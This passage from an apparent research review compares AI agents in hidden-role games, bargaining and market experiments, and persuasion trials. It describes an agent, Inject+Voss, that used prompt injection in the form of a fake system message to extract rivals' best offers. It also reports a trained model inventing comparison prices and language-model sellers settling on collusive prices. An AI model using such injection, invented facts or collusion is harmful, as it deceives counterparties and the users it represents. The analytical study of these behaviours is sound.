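Keeping track of the game state was a persistent problem, and some agents tried to protect players who were already dead. One team gave its model an extra module for memory and deduction, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same design won 45% of its games after training on games played by a stronger model.

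The organisers suggest a rule of thumb for other tournaments: if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point, the ranking reflects who survives errors rather than who plays well. They have also released a fixed set of opponents with low error rates, so that a new agent can't rise in the ranking just because its opponents break the rules.

### A face-down offer in Cattle Trade

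Cattle Trade adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of four matching animals. They buy animals at auction or challenge each other for them with hidden offers of money. A player's final score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. For example, three sets worth 1,250 in total score 3,750, which beats the 3,600 scored by two sets worth 1,800 in total.

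Players can bluff because their offers are hidden. Suppose Ana has three cows and Ben has the fourth. Each still has the opening hand of four 10s, one 50 and two money cards worth nothing. Ana places two money cards face down and asks for Ben's cow. He can take the money without looking and hand over the cow, or he can make a face-down counteroffer. If he counters, they reveal both offers and swap the money, and whoever offered more takes a cow from the other.

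If Ana's cards are a 50 and a 10, her offer is worth 60. If they are the two worthless cards, she is bluffing. Ben could counter with 10 coins.

| | Ana offered 60 | Ana offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts | He loses the cow and gains 60 coins | He loses the cow and gains nothing |
| Ben counters with 10 | He loses the cow and gains 50 coins | He pays 10 coins, keeps the cow and takes one of Ana's |

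Countering costs Ben only 10 coins either way. If taking one of Ana's cows instead of losing his own is worth 200 coins to him, he should counter whenever he thinks the chance of a bluff is above 5%. So Ana should bluff only if Ben has no money to counter with or is almost certain her offer is real.

Ana needs only memory to know that Ben has run out of money, because she can keep track of what he has paid and received. She needs theory of mind to know that he will trust her offer, because that depends on what he believes about her. He might trust it because her last three offers were generous. But theory of mind doesn't help her if he counters every offer.

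### A program in second place

Müller and Müller tested seven low-cost language models and three hand-written programs in 242 games. Of the programs, TrackerAgent records the cards it has seen and estimates how much money the other players have, SetRaceAgent does everything it can to complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The table gives the results from the 98 games that they used for the ranking. A pure bluff is an offer containing only worthless cards.

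| Player | TrueSkill rating | Pure bluffs | Hidden offers accepted | Points per coin spent | Auctions with a bid it couldn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% | 1.77 | 0% |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0% | 1.55 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% | 1.46 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% | 0.80 | 0.43% |
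| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% | 0.70 | 0.49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% | 0.74 | 0.47% |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% | 0.23 | 1.20% |

Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of its games, compared with the 25% expected if all players were equal. TrackerAgent won 53.6% and outranked the other six models. The top ratings have margins of error of about 3 points, so the order of the first few is uncertain, but TrackerAgent is clearly ahead of the weakest models.

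TrackerAgent never accepted a hidden offer, so nobody could bluff it. It reached second place by following fixed rules and keeping good records, without any general understanding of other players. The two best models also bluffed least. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted its offers to its opponents, offering nothing to those who were out of money and more than 500 coins to rich ones competing for valuable animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, once challenged another player for a goose when it had no money, and lost to a counteroffer of 10 coins.

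Müller and Müller conclude that efficient spending is more closely associated with success than any single skill. This is partly circular, because their measure of efficiency, points per coin, includes the final score. Bids that players couldn't pay are better evidence of poor bookkeeping, since the programs made none and the weakest model made the most.

The results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because all seven models were cheap and the researchers set their reasoning effort to low and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. The programs also received exact data, while the models worked from text descriptions. Players couldn't talk to one another, so the game tests bluffing with money but not persuasion.

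Müller and Müller compared their Cattle Trade ranking with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which draws largely on technical and academic tests. For the six models with figures in all three rankings, the rank correlation with Cattle Trade works out at 0.89 for Chatbot Arena and 0.26 for the index. This would fit a social domain that technical tests don't measure, but six models are very few, and some of the index scores came from models on much higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which came second among the models in Cattle Trade and last on the index, accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations.

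### Chess, poker and Werewolf in one arena

Game Arena allows a more direct comparison because the same models play several games on one platform. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf in February 2026. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put the two models at the top of all the rankings, including poker, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later published figures in which Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker.

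The larger ranking that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026 covers chess, poker and eight other games but not Werewolf, so it can't show how scores in those three games correlate. Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

In the new ranking, all 39 models played both chess and checkers, which are zero-sum board games with no hidden information. The rank correlation between the models' published ratings in the two games is 0.66. Claude Opus 5 is 26th in chess and 6th in checkers. Google's models take six of the top seven places in chess but only two of the top seven in checkers, which is another hint that one company's training affects the results. Since two such similar games correlate at only 0.66, a correlation of 0.5 between chess and Werewolf would be weak evidence that social reasoning is a separate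 domain.

Plomecka and colleagues also describe each model's skills. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game depends on each of six abilities, including planning, social reasoning and language. A model gets a high social score if it does well at the games with high ratings for social reasoning. These scores can't show whether social skill is a separate ability, because every win at such a game raises the social score, whatever caused the win.

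Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release. Opus did better at most of the board games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won their poker matches by 118 to 82 and their bargaining games by 8 to 2, with 12 draws. Plomecka and colleagues describe Opus as stronger in planning and GPT-5.6 Sol as stronger in social reasoning. But Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol in the board games it won, and GPT-5.6 Sol used more than twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining. The two models may therefore differ less in ability than in how much reasoning they use for each kind of game.

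### Planned deception in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf, with many more special powers. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day, all the players talk and vote on whom to execute. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which copies of one model played as the good team against copies of another as the evil team.

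In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who might be evil. A teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it of being evil. The Demon made the accusation, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player then used a power to check the dead player's role and confirmed that it was evil, so the good team trusted the Demon for the rest of the game and lost.

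This plan is hard to explain as bookkeeping alone, because the teammate had to foresee that someone might check its role and predict what the others would then believe about the Demon. In another game, an evil player who stood to become the next Demon joined the demands to execute the current Demon. It also persuaded the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the evil team win, to agree to be executed next if the game continued.

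Patel chose these examples because they were impressive, so they don't show how often such plans occur or succeed. The Clocktower ratings give a broader picture. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it would win about 92% of their games. In the ratings from Plomecka and colleagues, the same two models are 443 points apart in checkers and 1,386 in chess. The Clocktower gap would be close to zero if models had improved at board games but not at deception games.

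This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a single gain in general ability could have raised all three ratings. The result is evidence against the idea that social games lag far behind formal ones, but social reasoning could still be a separate domain in which developers are also making progress.

The evil players also had an unusual advantage because they were all copies of one model. An agent can predict a copy of itself fairly well, and it doesn't have to win the copy's trust. It might do much worse with other partners, as the self-play agent did in Diplomacy. An evil team with Astra as the Demon and other companies' models as its teammates would test alliance-building better.

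### Finding out why an agent won

Hidden-role games require social insight, memory, logic and rule-following, and a win rate doesn't show how much each contributed. To isolate the social part, organisers could have the same agents play Werewolf normally and then with the talk removed, leaving only votes and deaths. If an agent won as often without the talk, persuasion and spotting lies would have contributed little to its wins. Organisers could also add a program like TrackerAgent, which makes legal moves and remembers everything but ignores what the others say.

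By these standards, the Mafia ranking in MindGames is poor evidence of social insight. Cattle Trade is good evidence that low-cost models make serious mistakes with money, and that one of them can adapt its offers to its opponents. The sacrifice in Clocktower is much better evidence that a strong model can reason about what others will believe, although a single game can't show how reliably it does so.

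All of these rankings come from games between machines. Language models may share habits that make them easy for other models to read or deceive, so a model's high rank may partly reflect the opponents it faced. People may lie differently, hold grudges or vote out a player for talking too smoothly. Müller and Müller suggest adding human players to Cattle Trade and letting the agents talk. Neither Cattle Trade nor Clocktower yet has human ratings to compare with the models' scores, as chess does.

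## Bargaining and market experiments with AI agents

Researchers can judge a negotiation by how good the agreed price is, whereas a bluffing game ends with just a winner. In experiments since 2025, AI agents have often revealed the most they would pay or given in after a single refusal. Training corrected much of this in a small model, which suggests that the problem is partly how models tend to behave and not only a lack of ability. But training on one kind of bargaining helped mostly with similar kinds.

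### Measuring a bargain

Suppose Ben will sell his bicycle for 60 coins or more, Ana will pay up to 100, and neither knows the other's limit. They agree on 70. Ana gains 30 coins, because she would have paid 100, and Ben gains 10. Together they gain 40, which economists call the surplus. Ana's share of it is 75% and Ben's is 25%. (The Nash bargaining solution would set the price at 80.)

The joint gain is the sum of what both sides gain. If they negotiate only the price, the joint gain is 40 coins at any price from 60 to 100, and zero if the talks fail. Adding a second issue can increase the joint gain. If same-day delivery is worth 15 coins to Ana and costs Ben 5, a deal that includes it has a joint gain of 50. Negotiation researchers call talks about price alone distributive, and talks with room for such trades integrative.

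The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Agents that demand a larger share of the surplus often have a lower deal rate. With a surplus of 40 coins, an agent that insists on 75% and closes half its deals averages 15 coins per negotiation, while one that accepts half the surplus and closes 90% averages 18. A researcher who looked only at completed deals would prefer the first agent, because it earns 30 coins per deal and the second earns 20. A deal rate of 100% isn't ideal, because some negotiations should end without a deal, as this one should if Ana's limit were 50.

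### Warm and dominant agents

In the largest experiment so far, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Every agent then negotiated with every other agent over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The first version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

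All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from their instructions and from luck, not from model ability.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of self-interest). The table shows what the regressions in the first version imply for the two integrative scenarios when one score rises from 0 to 100 and the other stays at 0.

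| Outcome | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | From 57% to 73% | No clear effect |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +259 | No clear effect |
| Agent's own points, completed deals only | −61 | +41 |
| Joint points, all negotiations | +547 | No clear effect |
| Joint points, completed deals only | No clear effect | −11 |

An agent with zero for both traits averaged 1,199 points, and full warmth raised that by about 22%. This gain came entirely from reaching more deals. In completed deals, where the baseline average was 1,804, warm agents got about 3% less. They also created no more joint value per deal, so they weren't better at finding trades such as the delivery for Ana. Dominant agents got about 2% more from each deal but reduced joint value by 11 points out of about 4,300, a statistically reliable but tiny loss.

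When price was the only issue, warmth also raised the deal rate, from 55% to 73%, but it had no statistically significant effect on the value an agent claimed. MIT Sloan's statement that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones is therefore too broad for negotiations over price alone.

The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so warmth may be correlated with other qualities of the instructions. One agent that scored zero on both traits had the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible", and its failures count as evidence against coldness. Adding the same friendly paragraph to a random half of the instructions would better separate the effect of warmth from those other qualities. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in points between individual negotiations.

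The two traits can go together. The agent "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible, and it did well at both. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless means, and other agents often walked away from it. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is rude, so warmth may matter less when power is very unequal.

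The overall winner, NegoMate, had to work through its goals, limits and likely concessions before it started talking. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, compared with about 68% across the competition. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left on the other side.

A different agent, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value by using prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to obey someone other than its user. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from the opening one to its best and final one, and promising that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Inject+Voss then pressed for the best terms the other agent had revealed. The impression it left was among the worst 4%.

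### Agents that shop for people

The competition held the model constant and varied the instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead gave the same instructions to nine models, which acted as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, any deal would put the buyer over budget or the seller below cost, so the right decision was to refuse.

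OpenAI's o3 was the best at moving the price in its favour in both roles, but as a seller it closed few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced price and closing deals better, and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but closed too few deals, while GPT-3.5 and the two small Qwen models closed plenty of deals at small profits. Both sides lose if they miss a profitable deal, so Zhu and colleagues' description of the game as zero-sum is true only of the price once a deal is certain.

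The average discount depended more on which model was selling than on which was buying. It varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Sellers may have had more influence because they knew the cost as well as the list price.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weak agent costs its user. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from GPT-3.5, the average price was 14% lower than when R1 played both sides. Weak buyers facing R1 paid only 1% to 2% more. They write that the weak seller "earns 14.13% less", but this is the fall in price, and profit must fall by more. If Ben's bicycle sold for 69 coins instead of 80, the price would fall by 14%, but his gain would drop from 20 coins to 9.

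Several buyers paid more than the list price when their budgets allowed it. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked early for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller then asked for a price close to it. Other buyers kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until they reached the limit of 30 rounds.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues infer that a buyer with plenty of money stops pushing for a lower price once the price is within its budget. That would be a lack of effort, since the model and the products were the same. But the budget limit itself may produce part of the gap, because a buyer whose budget is close to cost can't accept a small discount without exceeding it.

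Haggling with a single seller doesn't test how an agent chooses whom to deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market with AI agents on both sides. It is designed to measure whether such markets make participants better off when information is unequal, and whether agents favour the first search result or the first proposal they receive. It also tests agents against psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection. The order in which an agent sees its options can matter more than its bargaining skill. Suppose three sellers would give Ana final prices of 90, 75 and 70 coins. If her agent accepts the first offer because it is within her budget, she pays 20 coins more than necessary, and better haggling with that seller would not have lowered the price.

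### Training a small model to bargain

A Microsoft team trained bargaining directly. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters that had already had training as an assistant. They call their method SocialRL. The only training signal is a score for the outcome of each negotiation. In the Marketplace task, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus,

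$$r=\frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}},$$

where $p$ is the price, $p_{\max}$ the buyer's limit and $p_{\min}$ the seller's. Ana's deal at 70 would score (100 − 70)/(100 − 60), or 0.75. Bargaining can therefore have a verifiable reward, as mathematics does, provided that the designers know both limits.

The table gives the scores on all six tasks, multiplied by 100. The scores in the trained column come from six copies of the small model, each trained on the task in its row.

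| Task | What the sides negotiate | Untrained | Trained | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Books, hats and balls | 58.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for camping | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| Craigslist | Price of a listed item | 31.8 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| Job Interview | Salary and four other terms | 47.9 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
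| Calendar | Time of a meeting | 30.1 | 54.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Marketplace | Price of a purchase | 17.4 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 72.7 | 98.5 |
| Average | | 38.9 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 70.8 |

Hua and colleagues also trained one copy on all six tasks in turn, and it averaged 62.7. So a small model can match GPT-5.2 at these tasks, though GPT-5.5 remains well ahead. The scores also depend on the opponents. The seller that let GPT-5.5 take 98.5% of the surplus was a weak opponent, and the trained copies may have learned the weaknesses of particular opponents, as some agents in the MindGames competition seem to have done.

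Before training, 62% of the model's opening messages in Marketplace revealed its maximum price or budget, and its first offer averaged 96% of that maximum. With Ana's limit of 100, it would have opened at 96. After training, it stopped revealing its maximum and would have opened at 36. On Craigslist, with a list price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, turned down $250 and bought the item for $190.

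The trained model also refused more offers. In CaSiNo, the untrained model once asked for all three packages of food, then settled for one package after a single refusal. Through training, the model learned to name a minimum and to give up the things it valued least. The share of its CaSiNo messages with polite wording rose from 16% to 59%, and the share with firm wording rose from 1% to 11%, a mixture like that of Therapist 2.0.

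In the Craigslist task, the model learned to justify its offers by citing the prices of similar items. The task provides no such prices, so the model made some of them up. Hua and colleagues treat this as a limitation. A reward based only on the final price will encourage any bluff that works, which a person who delegates a purchase may not want.

### Ability or disposition

Hua and colleagues attribute weak bargaining to the way assistants are trained. Developers reward models for being open, agreeable and quick to reach consensus, and an agent with those habits gives away its user's position. This explanation depends on distinguishing ability, which is what a model can do when its instructions and incentives call for it, from disposition, which is what it tends to do otherwise. The distinction matters for forecasts because a developer can change a disposition with a new prompt or a short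 round of training, so a model that looks weak in tests could improve suddenly.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose a similar cause. They point to research on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with whoever they are talking to. This tendency arises partly because people rate agreeable answers more highly.

The negotiation competition and SocialRL both support this view to some extent. In the competition, agents with the same model but different instructions got very different results. In SocialRL, at most 200 training steps per task raised the average score from 38.9 to 61.9. But training can also add abilities, not just bring out those a model already has. On the Craigslist task, rewards alone didn't improve the model, because it almost never tried a low opening offer and so had no successes to learn from. The researchers first had to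 train it on examples of negotiations with low opening offers.

Another experiment in the paper points to a missing ability, because a friendly disposition wouldn't explain why a model misjudges what its opponent will do next. Before training, the model could tell what the other side wanted about 62% of the time, but it predicted the other side's next action only about 54% of the time. Telling it to write out both judgments made it bargain worse, and its average score on four tasks fell from 45.4 to 35.3. Training on examples that included the judgments raised the score to 54.6, compared with 50.0 for examples without them. Accuracy at predicting the next action rose by about 30 percentage points, and models that predicted it more accurately also bargained better.

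There is less evidence on the strongest models. Hua and colleagues report that frontier models routinely abandon contested positions after little resistance, but the detailed analysis of concessions and leaked limits covers the 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.5, which is also an assistant, took almost the entire surplus in Marketplace, so assistant training doesn't rule out hard bargaining. A direct test would be to tell GPT-5.2 to open low, hide its limit and refuse the first two offers. If its scores rose to those of GPT-5.5, it must already have had the ability. A stricter test would compare copies of one model before and after assistant training, once both had learned the task format.

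Models can depart from good strategy even when nobody is pushing them for a concession, so agreeableness is unlikely to explain every such error. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in sealed auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If Ana values a painting at 100 coins, she should bid exactly 100. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price she pays but could lose her the painting, and a higher one could make her pay more than it is worth to her. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only one, though it usually came close. The item would still have gone to the bidder who valued it most every time, and 30 trials per model is a small sample.

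Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, had people, language models and Bayesian agents play the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents were programs without any assistant training that assigned probabilities to what the other players wanted and updated them after seeing those players' choices. They made aggressive offers that the others often rejected, yet they gained the most surplus. This seems to conflict with the advantage of warm agents in the competition. The results may differ because a refusal does little harm if the other side keeps trading but a lot if it walks away.

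### Whether bargaining is a single skill

SocialRL also allows a causal test within social tasks, because Hua and colleagues tested every trained copy of the model on all six tasks. The table shows how scores changed from the untrained model, in points out of 100. Changes of up to about 3 points could be noise.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
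|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +7.3 | +1.5 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| CaSiNo | +1.4 | +2.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | +26.5 | −3.2 | −3.5 | +31.7 |
| Job Interview | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +11.5 | +7.2 | −1.3 |
| Calendar | +2.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 | −16.8 | +23.9 | −0.2 |
| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | +18.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 | +66.4 |

Training on either price task, Craigslist or Marketplace, greatly improved scores on the other. Craigslist training even raised Marketplace scores more than Craigslist scores, although Marketplace scores started much lower. Neither did much for the other four tasks, and Marketplace training lowered Job Interview scores. Calendar training lowered scores on both Craigslist and Job Interview. Apart from the gains between the two price tasks, Job Interview training helped most broadly, raising scores by 7.2 points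 on Calendar and about 3 on the two division tasks.

The training seems to have taught this model tactics for particular kinds of negotiation. If strategic social reasoning were a single ability that training strengthens as a whole, more of the results in the table would be positive. Opening very low is a good tactic when price is the only issue, but it may be useless or harmful when the sides have five terms to trade. A larger model might learn something more general from the same training.

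Separate skills can also build on each other. When one copy trained on all six tasks in turn, starting with Calendar, its Calendar score rose from 62.1 to 75.8 while it practiced the two division tasks. The order of training mattered too. The final average was 62.7, but only 56.2 when the tasks were in a deliberately bad order.

None of these studies tested the same models at mathematics, so their results can only be compared roughly with mathematical rankings. Reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and R1 are much better at mathematics than the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 earned the most profit as a seller in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. In SocialRL, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same average scores (62.5, 61.9 and 61.3), although OpenAI's models improved greatly at mathematics over the same period. This second comparison would be unfair if the newer models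 ran with little or no reasoning.

GPT-5.5 then scored 9.5 points higher than GPT-5.2, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the two price tasks. Larger models also generally got better prices in both roles when Zhu and colleagues compared six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Bargaining performance improves with general progress in AI, but in these results it has correlated only loosely with performance in mathematics.

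### Running a business

A shopkeeper needs to bargain with suppliers and remember what is in stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Backlund and Petersson designed the benchmark to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to pursue one goal over a long period. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had suggested that models already strong in other ways lacked this ability.

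The company Andon Labs later extended the test to a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 and added an Arena in which several agents, each running one vending machine, compete. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, lists similar tests for online shops and supermarkets. It also notes that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. In the Arena, an agent might lose because a rival set better prices or because it forgot to restock. Running the same agent alone under the same conditions would help to distinguish these causes, since forgetting to restock would lower its profits in both settings.

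The table sorts the failures in this section by their most likely cause.

| Failure | Evidence | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paying more than the budget | 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer | Arithmetic, or failure to follow instructions |
| Getting worse over a long run | Vending-Bench | Memory and coherence |
| Obeying a false system message | Inject+Voss | Poor security |
| Revealing the maximum price | 62% of the untrained model's openings in Marketplace | Disposition |
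| Giving way after one refusal | The food packages in CaSiNo | Disposition or weak strategy |
| Haggling after a final offer | Weak buyers in the study by Zhu and colleagues | Weak strategy |
| Misjudging the other side's next move | 54% accuracy before training | Weak strategy |

The first cause is open to some doubt. Zhu and colleagues report that o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4%, although o3 is far better at mathematics. A separate model judged whether the two sides had agreed, so some of the recorded violations may be that model's mistakes.

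Ordinary software can prevent several of these failures. Albayaydh and Zhao built a program that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before the other agent receives it, which made both models' results less variable. A similar check could block any payment above Ana's budget, but it couldn't determine whether Ben is bluffing when he calls an offer final.

### High prices without an agreement

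Sellers can also gain by not competing, even without talking to each other. Suppose two shops each pay 60 coins for every bicycle they sell, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop as long as its price is no more than 100. If both shops charge 100, they split the customers and each earns 50 × 40 = 2,000 coins a day. A shop that cuts its price to 99 gets every customer and earns 3,900 that day. But if its rival responds by charging 60 from then on, neither shop can earn anything more. A shop that expects this response does better to keep its price at 100, which earns it 4,000 coins in two days.

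Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that learning algorithms in simulated markets settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The earlier result is a reason for caution in treating the later one as evidence of social reasoning, because a simple algorithm can arrive at high prices by trial and error, without theory of mind or any knowledge of what a rival is.

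An algorithm that charges high prices may have learned a strategy, or it may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Researchers can check by forcing one seller to cut its price for a day. If the other seller also cuts its price and both later return to the high price, the threat of retaliation is probably keeping prices up. If the other seller doesn't react, the high price is more likely a mistake that a better competitor could exploit.

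## Persuasion experiments with human participants

In persuasion experiments, AI agents talk to people rather than to other machines, as they do in most bargaining experiments. In 2026 they beat debating champions and professional fundraisers at changing opinions and raising money. They seem to have won mainly by giving people more information, and there is little sign that they won by understanding each person better. Most of the change in opinion wore off within months.

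### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose 300 volunteers rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that the state pension age should rise. A computer then randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. The first group talks to an AI that argues for the rise, the second to a person who argues for it, and the third to an AI that chats about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the groups now average 64, 58 and 52, the AI's effect is 12 points (64 − 52) and the person's is 6 (58 − 52), so the AI's effect is 6 points larger.

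The gardening group is needed because people's answers can change between two surveys even if nobody tries to persuade them. Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk politics with an AI may be unusually easy to persuade.

An average effect of 12 points can mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest not at all. It doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides, since a person who goes from 20 to 32 is still opposed. Some researchers therefore measure behaviour as well, such as how much people give to charity.

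Early trials found little difference, on average, between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier results and found an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied a good deal between studies, depending on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message.

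Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 debate people online. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Without that information, its lead was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31). Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that AI was more persuasive even than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Those people were crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, rather than professional persuaders.

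Experienced debaters did better against an older model. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 of them. Raters judged who had debated better, not whether anyone had changed their mind.

### Model size and training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a language model persuasive. The study, later published in *Science*, is probably the largest of its kind. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. In three experiments, UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports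 more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part more than once.

The average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added to it.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, Llama models | 2.32 |
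| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The first two rows come from a fitted line in which multiplying computing power by $k$ adds $1.59\log_{10}k$ points. The cleanest evidence for this effect comes from open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in exactly the same way, where a tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among models whose training companies had finished in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, and the true figure could be zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, larger than that of GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), although both are probably much larger models.

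To choose the most persuasive reply, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the predictor scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one.

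Using a predictor to choose between replies raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o had used about 50 times as much computing power in training, a difference that corresponds to about 2.7 points on the fitted line. The method helped commercial models less, possibly because their replies varied less, leaving the predictor little to choose between.

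Larger models with the same later training persuade better, so persuasiveness follows general capability to some extent. Among the best models, however, differences in later training matter more than size. Later training may improve persuasion without targeting it. OpenAI has not published its training methods, and the newer GPT-4o may have become more persuasive as a side effect of, say, learning to give fuller answers.

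The experiments also provide little evidence about mathematics. The 19 models didn't include o1, o3 or R1, so the results can't show whether heavy training on problems with checkable answers makes a model more persuasive. A direct test would compare V3 with R1, as the theory-of-mind studies did, but would measure how much each model changes people's opinions.

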